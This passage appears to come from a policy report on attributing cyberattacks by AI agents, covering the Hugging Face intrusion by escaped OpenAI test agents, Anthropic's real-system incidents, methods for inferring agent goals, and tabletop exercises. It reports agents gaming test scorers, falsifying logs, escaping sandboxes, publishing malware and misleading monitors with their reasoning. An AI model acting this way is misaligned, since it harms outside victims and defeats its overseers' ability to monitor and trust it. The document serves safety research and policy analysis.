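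It isn't clear how much of this Hugging Face had understood by 17 July, when it was still working out what the intruder had reached. Even an investigator who had seen the pattern should have been cautious. Suppose they had initially put the chance of an escaped test at 2 percent, because no fully autonomous attack had yet been confirmed, and thought an escaped test was 20 times more likely than a human operation to go after benchmark answers. The odds of an escaped test would rise from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of about 29 percent. A human operation would still have seemed more likely, although the intrusion was in fact an escaped test.

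The hostname of OpenAI's package server was a stronger clue to where the agents came from, but attackers often hijack other people's servers, so OpenAI could have been another victim. OpenAI inquired that day as a worried customer, which would have fitted that explanation well.

An investigator could responsibly have told a minister only that an AI agent had carried out the attack, that its owner was unknown, and that the evidence did not show whether anyone had ordered it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all helped to run the ExploitGym benchmark on their models. An investigator who recognised the test could therefore have asked those three companies to check whether any of their agents had escaped.

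### If the owner had stayed silent or been foreign

If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators would probably still have traced the attack to its network. Hugging Face had the server's hostname and the agents' storage account. While stopping the attack, it had also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had used as a base. Police could have asked the companies hosting these services who had connected to them.

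They would have found it much harder to establish whether anyone at OpenAI had ordered the intrusion. The recovered logs included submissions to the test, which supported an accident, but anyone planning a real theft could have used a test as cover. OpenAI was silent until 20 July because it did not know what its agents had done, but officials might have taken that silence as a sign of guilt. A government that demands an explanation within a day may get a sincere denial from an agent's owner who has not yet found the relevant logs.

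Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That seems right, because American officials would have seen a Chinese laboratory's server linked to the theft of passwords and private code from a company that much of the AI industry relies on. If the laboratory had explained that its model was trying to cheat in a test, the explanation would have been very hard to believe, even though it was true. The paper describing ExploitGym is public, so a spy could have planted fragments of the test to make an operation look like an accident.

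The laboratory could have made the story credible only by showing its internal records to outsiders. OpenAI shared an unusual amount. It gave two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and let them work in its offices for six days. Chinese and American laboratories would be equally unlikely to give investigators from the other country the same access to an unreleased model.

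A suspicious government could also question the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated to deceive the test's scoring system. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors receive. Investigators from a rival state would have little reason to accept that assurance without checking the computers that stored those logs.

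### Which evidence decided each case

The two cases would have looked much alike to the organisations under attack. In both, agents explored networks, collected passwords and copied data faster than people could. Hugging Face's later statement that no human had directed the "individual steps" would also have been true of most steps in the 2025 campaign. The evidence that distinguished the cases came from elsewhere:

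| Question | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI agent do most of the work? | Yes, according to Anthropic's records of requests | Yes, according to Hugging Face's logs and those it recovered from the agents |
| Who was running the agent? | A Chinese state-sponsored group, on evidence that Anthropic has not published | OpenAI, because its files matched Hugging Face's findings |
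| Did anyone order the intrusion? | Yes; Anthropic saw operators choose targets and approve attacks | No, according to OpenAI's records of the test and its agents' reasoning |

The company running the model therefore had the most important evidence on whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. It is less clear whether the company also had the most important evidence on who was running the agent. Anthropic may have linked the 2025 operators to China through its account records, intelligence from a government, or both. In the other case, Hugging Face had enough evidence to lead investigators to OpenAI's network, and OpenAI recognised its own agents only after comparing findings with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's most important evidence was its list of stolen credentials and the names of the servers and accounts involved, since the agents' behaviour was equally consistent with a human operation.

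Both companies had an interest in what they reported. OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own is easy to believe because it was so damaging. Its statement that nobody ordered the attack is more convenient for the company, so it matters that METR could read the agents' reasoning. In that reasoning, the agents appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. However, METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Anthropic has not described a comparable outside review of the evidence linking its 2025 attackers to the Chinese state.

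## Assessing what an agent was trying to do

OpenAI's records showed that nobody had ordered the Hugging Face intrusion, but they don't explain why agents taking a hacking test attacked a company that had no part in the test. Officials will want an explanation of any harmful agent's behavior, and some participants in RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by AI agents asked for psychological analysis of the AI. It is doubtful whether an AI model has a psychology, but investigators can look for a motive in a narrower sense.

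### What "motive" means for a machine

Here, an agent's motive means a goal that predicts what it does across different situations. If an agent's goal is a high test score, it should change its methods when the scoring changes and stop once it has secured that score. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". People use it on chess programs, and it doesn't imply that the program or agent feels anything.

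Investigators can predict little from an agent's goal unless they also know what the agent takes to be true. An agent that treats a network as a simulation may attack it while pursuing an otherwise harmless goal. "Belief" needs the same narrow reading as "motive". Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Knowing an agent's goal helps officials predict what the agent will do next and what might stop it, but it does not show where the goal came from. An agent might collect passwords because its operator told it to, because a planted document called for it, or because its training rewarded getting past obstacles.

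Human motives are a poor guide to what an AI agent was trying to do. Graves, who argues for treating AI agents as a counterintelligence problem, points out that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, or because of coercion. She also discusses Anthropic's explanation that models resorted to blackmail in its simulated companies because they had learned from fiction in which AI systems resist being shut down. Calling such resistance "fear" would hide the difference between two possible causes. A model imitating that fiction should resist mainly in situations that resemble the stories, while one with a general goal of staying in operation should also resist in undramatic situations.

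### Changing the situation

Investigators can test an agent's goal most directly by creating a situation in which the suspected goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose an embassy's agent keeps sending visa files to an outside website that converts documents. It may only need a converter, or someone may have instructed it to deliver the files there. Investigators could install a converter on the embassy's own computers and rerun the task. If the agent switches to the local converter, it probably only needed the conversion. If it still sends the files to the website, delivering them there seems to be part of its goal.

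Anthropic did something similar with three of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. It had told the models that they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with almost the same name, and attacked it. The researchers cut off the record of the episode at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue:

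| What the researchers added | How often the model still accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised changed the model's behaviour a lot. Evidence that the company was real hardly mattered, because the model had already accepted that. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it believed the attack was authorised.

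Claude Mythos 5 behaved differently. To break into another fictional company, it decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. When the researchers added signs that the site was real, the share of reruns in which it reasoned that the site might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. With or without those signs, it acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of reruns. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, but in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated site to use instead. The goal that best predicts this behavior is finishing the exercise. Avoiding harm to real systems influenced it only when it had conclusive evidence that the site was real.

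Edited reruns can mislead because the model is continuing its own earlier misconduct. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the exercise's limits right before its next action, it stopped in 90 percent of reruns. When it took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in 40 percent. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in all three incidents. Investigators who rerun only the last few steps could mistake momentum for a settled goal. They should also start some reruns from before the misconduct began.

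### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's chain of thought sometimes accurately reflects its motive. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real but treated it as part of the exercise, which is consistent with its behavior in the reruns.

Mythos 5's reasoning was much less reliable. The model described what it found as simulated in 72 percent of its actions and clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1 percent. The researchers showed the same results, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the episode. Those copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems, so the model could recognise the evidence but rarely did while pursuing the task.

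Reasoning like this can mislead an automated monitor as well as a person. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 episode, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's claims about a simulation made them look permissible. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. But in the incident with an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged nothing until it could read the reasoning, where the model had acknowledged the harm. Investigators should examine an episode both with and without the agent's reasoning.

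Investigators can also pause a copy of the agent and question it, which nobody can do with a human suspect, but the answers depend heavily on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it had admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, in 56 percent of cases it went back to insisting that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in 7 percent. These shifts may show only that the model answers differently when a question is worded differently, although an interrogator would see them as signs of a guilty conscience in a person.

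Even an accurate record of an agent's reasoning may not reveal an adversary, because the agent may be repeating a false story its operator told it, such as the one used in the 2025 espionage campaign. If the reasoning mentions an exercise or permission, investigators need to find out who supplied that idea. In Anthropic's incidents, the false statement about internet access was in the company's own instructions, but a hostile operator could have written the same sentence.

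There is some reason to trust an agent's reasoning when the agent does not expect anyone to judge it. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried hard to falsify the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though it appeared in the same records. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. A developer that began rewarding or punishing what models write there might lose this evidence.

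### Translating internal activity into text

Investigators who distrust what a model writes can examine its internal activations instead. The newest tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into ordinary English. It comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and it uses three copies of the model:

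1. The first copy reads some text, and the researchers record its activations.
2. The second copy receives those activations and writes a passage describing them.
3. The third copy receives only the passage and tries to reconstruct the activations.
4. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The idea is that if a third copy of the model can reconstruct the activations from a passage, the passage must have captured something about them. But a passage could help that copy and still mislead a human reader, because the training does not directly reward truth. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the passages sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was absent from the original text. Researchers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they have no similar check for a false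 statement about the model's reasoning.

Anthropic tested the tool on a model that it had trained to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and less than 3 percent without it, so the tool clearly helped, but most attempts still failed. The test also does not show whether the tool could distinguish a planted motive from one that arose by accident, because the only motive tested was planted.

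The results from the Mythos 5 incident are suggestive at best. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tool's text indicated that the surroundings were real. At other points the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing". The tool may only have been describing the model's text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, though the description could suggest that the model knew better. Anthropic regards the internal evidence as inconclusive on its own. A government would also usually need the supplier's cooperation to collect it.

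### Audits and models that recognise tests

In an alignment audit, researchers put a model through many invented scenarios and record how often it misbehaves. An audit can show how surprising a particular incident would be if no adversary were involved, though it can't explain the incident. After its incidents, Anthropic gave several models tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated test environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 never tried.

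If an agency's agent runs on Mythos 5 and breaks out of its restrictions while attempting an impossible task, investigators don't need an adversary to explain the behaviour. The same behaviour from Mythos 5.1 would justify a longer search for planted instructions. This comparison is rough because the results depend on how the automated auditor builds its scenarios, and a real task may differ from all of them.

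An audit can also miss misbehavior if it doesn't test the situation in which the misbehavior occurs. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that its models could misbehave this severely. The company had never tested them on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and that could not be solved within the permitted limits.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models often say when they suspect a test, but Anthropic's autoencoders also found signs of suspicions that models didn't state. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, these signs appeared 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested. They appeared on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of the real conversations that Anthropic examined.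 The autoencoders may be wrong in individual cases, but the difference suggests that a model under audit is often responding to cues it wouldn't encounter in ordinary use.

Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know whether they would have done the same to real targets.

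The real incidents show the danger of an agent misjudging whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that models may be biased towards assuming they are in one because so much of their training takes place in simulations. An armed force that trains its agents mostly in war games could give them the same bias.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion mainly wanted to find out how their test was scored. The first account had said they were there to steal the answers. METR's explanation depends on what the agents already had.

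Each ExploitGym task required an agent to use a specified flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proved it had broken in. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to complete this way. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they didn't submit the ones they could calculate. They therefore needed to learn how the scorer worked to deceive it.

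They were wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag. The goal of passing the test led to an attack on another company only because of this false belief.

The direct evidence about motive is less decisive than METR's summary. METR had an AI system label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

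| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

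The first two reasons overlap almost completely. When the system chose one main reason for each agent, it labeled about 60 percent as wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 percent as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not check these labels in detail. Its conclusion has stronger support from two other findings: the agents could already calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

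Wanting a high score does not explain everything the agents did. Some accepted tasks from other agents that were likely to ruin their own chances, such as taking down the program they had to attack, to see whether a modified version would replace it. METR describes this as altruism towards "peers". It matters to an investigator because an offer of a better score might not have stopped agents that would give up their own result to help the group. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be enough to explain this behavior.

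METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with the agents' reasoning, and it interviewed nine researchers. It could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. So METR couldn't change the situation to see how the agents would respond, and had to infer their goals from what they had written.

METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of that material, although about 5 percent of the attackers ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying in its reviews but could not rule it out.

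An outsider without these records would probably have kept the first explanation, because stealing the answers is the obvious reason to copy datasets related to hacking tests. The theft itself would not have shown that the agents could already calculate the flags.

### How Anthropic revised its own account

Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents shows what can go wrong when investigators rely on an agent's stated beliefs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week after its review began, Anthropic called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three, an unreleased research model, had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real.

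The September assessment changed both conclusions: it found the models' reasoning biased and judged that they had been reckless about the possible harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When researchers reran the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

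That figure is hard to interpret. If every ten actions gave the model a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If it kept carrying the same justification forward, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely. In another rerun, the researchers offered the model a way to abandon the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed. The model accepted every time within four turns of losing its original target, which is evidence against it having a fixed aim of attacking outsiders.

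Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. This is fairly strong evidence about the models' actions, which Anthropic could read in full for the three incidents it studied in depth, but weaker evidence about whether their statements were sincere. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about the risk of harm, so they could not all have been honest reports, though the researchers found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. A lack of concealment doesn't rule out an adversary, because an agent that has accepted an adversary's false story about an authorised exercise has no reason to hide anything.

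The company could use every method described above because it had access to the models, their internal activity, the records and the details of their training. It also searched about 481 million other transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Outsiders had almost none of this evidence, and the two victims the company had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, but an investigator could not have learned that from its actions, which would have suggested a criminal. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, registered with a disposable email address and published malware that ran on 15 outside systems. It then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database.

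Anthropic was judging its own product, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning, though they can't repeat the tests of internal activity without access to the model. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR expects a full investigation of an incident like these, including tracing the behaviour to its source in training, to take weeks or months. Officials who have to respond within days will work from something closer to Anthropic's July account.

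### Treating an agent as a trusted insider

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge people whose thoughts they can't inspect. Graves proposes adapting that experience by giving responsibility for AI agents to counterintelligence officers who work for the agency, not the supplier. She would apply this only to agents with trusted access, some freedom to act and enough influence to shape what the agency believes. The officer would regularly ask:

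- which agents used which datasets, and which intelligence reports they helped to shape;
- whether an agent behaved differently in high-stakes work than in routine work;
- whether its visible answers matched what inspection tools suggested about its internal activity.

The officer would also vet each model again periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff. Each new review would consider changes in the threat, the model's training and its use, and any new kinds of failure developers had discovered.

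These checks could reveal that an agent no longer deserves trust, but most would not show whether an adversary was responsible. If an agent behaves differently in routine and high-stakes work, the cause could be a backdoor that responds to certain subjects or a misaligned model that mistakes routine work for a test. Some subverted agents might even be less likely to show a mismatch between their answers and their internal activity, because an agent that follows a planted policy as if it were genuine isn't concealing anything.

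Records of access are more promising, because they can reveal an unexplained interest in files that one foreign government would particularly want.

Graves's historical cases suggest another source of evidence. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while spying for Moscow. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, and routine monitoring did not catch him. The FBI identified him with evidence from a Russian source. Similarly, intelligence from inside a foreign service could establish that the service had subverted an AI agent, even when no examination of the agent could.

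The comparison with human spies can also mislead officers. Hanssen and Ames worked for a foreign service, and officers trained on such cases learn to look for one behind an insider. A misaligned model has no such service behind it, but an officer who expects to find one may see a pattern in whatever files the agent happened to open.

### Warning signs of a loss of control

Intelligence services also use a method called Indications and Warning, in which analysts decide in advance what signs would precede a threat and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply it to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They propose seven indicators and report that each has already appeared in some form in experiments or in use. They designed the scheme to track a general risk, not to diagnose a single incident, but an agency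 that adopted it would see the same signs when someone subverted one of its agents. The last column considers whether they would look any different:

| Indicator | What it covers | Would it look different in a subverted agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned | Probably not; an adversary would want the same secrecy |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get around human control | Only if the choice of people served an outsider |
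| Deception | Creating false beliefs through misstatement or omission | Probably not |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Probably not; an adversary also benefits if the agent keeps running |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or data beyond set limits | Perhaps; the data may go somewhere an outsider can collect it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation | Often; clean copies of the model should make the same mistake, but a planted document affects only agents that read it |
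| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | Perhaps; a sudden change after one update or new record suggests tampering |

The three most useful indicators depend on information beyond the agent's own behaviour, such as where its data went, how clean copies behave or when its records changed. Even these can fail, because an adversary could tamper with an agent gradually to imitate drift, and an agent acting on its own might store files on a server that a foreign service happened to be watching.

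The scheme also has warning levels from 0 to 5:

| Level | Signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
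| 5 | Control measures fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

These levels measure how serious the signs are, regardless of their cause. Suppose a foreign service plants the same false policy in the shared memory of several ministries' agents. The agents begin copying restricted files, omit this from their reports and restore their own access when administrators remove it. Officials would see deception, concealment, unauthorised acquisition, self-preserving behaviour and measurable harm. Under Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scheme, this would be close to level 4, and a government might conclude it was losing control of its AI.

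## Choosing a response before the origin is known

A minister who learns that AI agents across the government are hiding what they do has to respond, even if analysts can't say whether a foreign service is behind it. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise explored how officials might choose a response. Policy analysts and current and former US officials advised a fictional president on a deadly cyberattack before they knew who or what had caused it.

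### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and notetakers recorded which judgments the discussion depended on and what participants wished they had.

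In the first turn, participants learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world. The briefing didn't identify a culprit. Participants had to decide whom they suspected, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

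The second turn was set a week later. Participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted. The facilitator asked participants to review their earlier advice and decide what to do next.

### China as an enemy or a partner

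In every run, participants tried to work out who was responsible and whether China was involved, because their advice depended on it:

| Suspected culprit | Response that participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
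| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

A government would find it very hard to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Chinese officials who saw an American fleet heading for the Taiwan Strait would be unlikely to coordinate a shutdown of their networks with Washington. If the United States asked for help first, it would have to tell China, which might be the attacker, what systems were failing.

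Participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. That makes sense if the action would prevent the next attack, but mobilising against China would not stop an agent that China doesn't control. The fear of another attack is therefore a reason to act fast, but not to choose that response.

### Measures that don't depend on the culprit

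Participants therefore also looked for attribution-neutral responses, meaning measures worth taking whoever or whatever caused the attack. They called these "no-regret" options and identified three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

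"No-regret" measures can do a lot of damage, so the name is slightly misleading. For example, a hospital may depend on the data centre that officials isolate. Participants knew this and asked for estimates of the wider social and economic effects. They also didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, since private companies own most of the machines and many of the robots may come from abroad.

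"No-regrets" also describes preparations made before any crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting in January on "no-regrets" steps the US government could take against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. A good example is protecting the parameters of advanced models, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends. This makes it harder for a foreign service to steal a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

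*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that a response to a loss of control should still work when officials are bad at detecting and verifying incidents. Its own framework makes this difficult, because it prescribes different measures for two kinds of incident, and an official who can't tell which kind is under way doesn't know which measures to use. For "accidental" incidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, it recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic cut-offs designed for a quick reset, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls too far. For "adversarial" incidents, where an AI is deliberately undermining human control, it recommends measures that officials escalate step by step.

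Both sets of measures include isolating systems, splitting up networks and restricting access to computing power. They differ more in how the measures end. After an accident, officials can restore service once they have broken the link that caused it. An AI working against them might have left dormant copies on other machines, so Gruetzemacher wants officials to eliminate the threat before they relax any measures. A foreign operator could also send in another agent as soon as the networks reopened. Cutting off a data centre is a sensible first step whatever the cause, but officials need some idea of the cause before they can safely reconnect it.

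Responders also can't be sure that a cut-off would work. AI companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade shutdown, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Some of RAND's participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles, so that the switches would still work if the software was compromised.

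### What participants wished they had

Participants wanted a team that could analyse AI models and their attacks during a crisis. They weren't sure whether the government should build one or rely on the AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Smith and colleagues include in this work tracing agents to their origin or owner and finding out whether an attack was accidental or intentional.

Tracing an attack and establishing intent are worth keeping separate. In the Hugging Face case, tracing could lead to OpenAI but could not show whether anyone there had ordered the attack. A government that had funded only better tracing would have had a suspect without knowing the suspect's intentions.

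In the second turn, participants also asked for a psychological analysis of the agent. They had to guess its goals to choose a response, and they hoped understanding its motivations would help them communicate with it. Most methods for inferring an agent's goal require a copy of the model and many reruns. Participants suggested capturing versions of the agent for study, which would be a necessary first step.

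The rest of their list was less about finding the cause than about surviving the attack:

- a way to shut down selected robots, vehicles and control systems with the companies that make and run them;
- ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis;
- a means of counterattacking an uncontrolled agent;
- communications that the agent could not have compromised;
- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
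- a back channel to China, set up in advance.

They also wanted plans for talking to the public, and in two runs they disagreed about what to tell people. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that this could destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

### How much four runs can show

RAND's participants included former deputy secretaries and current officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. But most of the people in the room were analysts from RAND and other research organisations:

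| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 33 |

Only the fourth run resembled a real meeting of officials. The researchers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs and don't report how many participants favoured each response. The results are therefore more useful as a list of problems that informed people notice than as a forecast of what a government would do.

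The exercise also did not test whether better attribution would have helped. Participants said they needed it, but they got none until the second turn, when the briefing gave them the answer. Real investigators would more likely have offered an uncertain finding, which participants might have ignored, argued over or trusted too much. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let participants analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Such runs would be more useful if participants sometimes received a wrong answer.

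RAND Europe has since run three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT. These exercises included more officials, but they centred on criminal misuse, so they do little to test the choice between confronting China and asking for its help.

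### What a trace is worth if a state might fake it

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why an uncertain finding can be hard to use. Officials think there is an 80 percent chance that a state directed the attack and a 20 percent chance that an uncontrolled agent carried it out. Investigators then find a trace that points to an uncontrolled agent, such as logs, left on a server the agents used, that appear to show them taking a laboratory's hacking test. Such a trace turns up in 80 percent of cases with an uncontrolled agent and in 5 percent of cases with a state.

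It helps to imagine 1,000 crises like this one:

1. An uncontrolled agent is responsible for 200 of them, and the trace appears in 160.
2. A state is responsible for the other 800, and the trace appears in 40.
3. So the trace appears in 200 crises, and in 160 of those, or 80 percent, the agent was uncontrolled.

The trace has raised the chance of an uncontrolled agent from 20 to 80 percent, assuming that no state would plant it. But a state might plant the trace as a false flag, to make its own operation look like the work of an uncontrolled agent. If states faked the trace in 40 percent of the 760 state-directed crises where it didn't arise naturally, there would be 304 fakes, and the trace would appear in 344 of the 800 state-directed crises, or 43 percent. It would still appear in 160 crises with an uncontrolled agent. The chance that the agent was uncontrolled would then be 160 out of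 504, or about 32 percent.

Investigators have found the same logs whether the agent acted on its own or for an adversary. A state may not have faked them, but the possibility that it did removes most of their value as evidence.

The possibility of faking reduces the value of a missing trace less than that of a found one. If no state would fake the trace, not finding it lowers the chance that the agent is uncontrolled from 20 to 5 percent. If states might fake it, not finding it is still nearly as informative, lowering the chance to 8 percent.

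Investigators have reason to worry about planted evidence. According to *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015), which studied data from hacking contests, an adversary has much more scope to plant evidence in a cyberattack than in other kinds of warfare. Planted evidence doesn't have to fool professionals to be useful. The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, points out that a false flag may be aimed at the public, because people who doubt the official account will be less willing to support a response.

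SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* quotes Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company Mandiant, who thought states might avoid false flags because they don't want everyone using them. Herbert Lin, who researches cyber policy at Stanford University, says attackers can't be sure of hiding their identity. A state caught planting logs would look guiltier than if it had planted none. But blaming a machine seems less risky than blaming another country, because no third government would be angry. Past restraint may therefore not be a good guide to whether states would blame an AI agent.

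### Adding the cost of each mistake

Officials can't choose a response from the probability alone, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose cooperating with a guilty state means a loss of 60 points, and mobilising against an innocent one means a loss of 100. Either response loses nothing if it is right. Neutral defence, which uses only the attribution-neutral measures, loses 20 points whether the state is guilty or innocent.

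If *p* is the chance that a state directed the attack, the expected costs are:

- cooperation: 60 × *p*
- mobilisation: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- neutral defence: 20

Cooperation is cheaper than neutral defence when *p* is below one third, and mobilisation is cheaper when *p* is above 80 percent. Neutral defence is the best choice anywhere in between. The evidence in the example leads to these results:

| What investigators know | Chance of state direction | Cost of cooperating | Cost of mobilising | Cost of neutral defence |
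|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 48 | 20 | 20 |
| They found a trace that no state would fake | 20% | 12 | 80 | 20 |
| They found a trace that a state might fake | 68% | 41 | 32 | 20 |
| They found no trace, though a state might have faked one | 92% | 55 | 8 | 20 |

Officials who overlook the possibility of a false flag will cooperate and put the expected loss at 12. It is actually 41, the highest of the three responses. Mobilising would also be a mistake, even though a state is still the more likely culprit.

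### Which conclusions survive other numbers

Nobody can measure these costs, and two officials could reasonably disagree about them by a factor of two. The next table changes one number at a time and assumes in each case that investigators have found a trace a state might fake:

| Change to the example | Chance of state direction | Range in which neutral defence is best | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
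| None | 68% | 33–80% | Neutral defence |
| Neutral defence costs 10 | 68% | 17–90% | Neutral defence |
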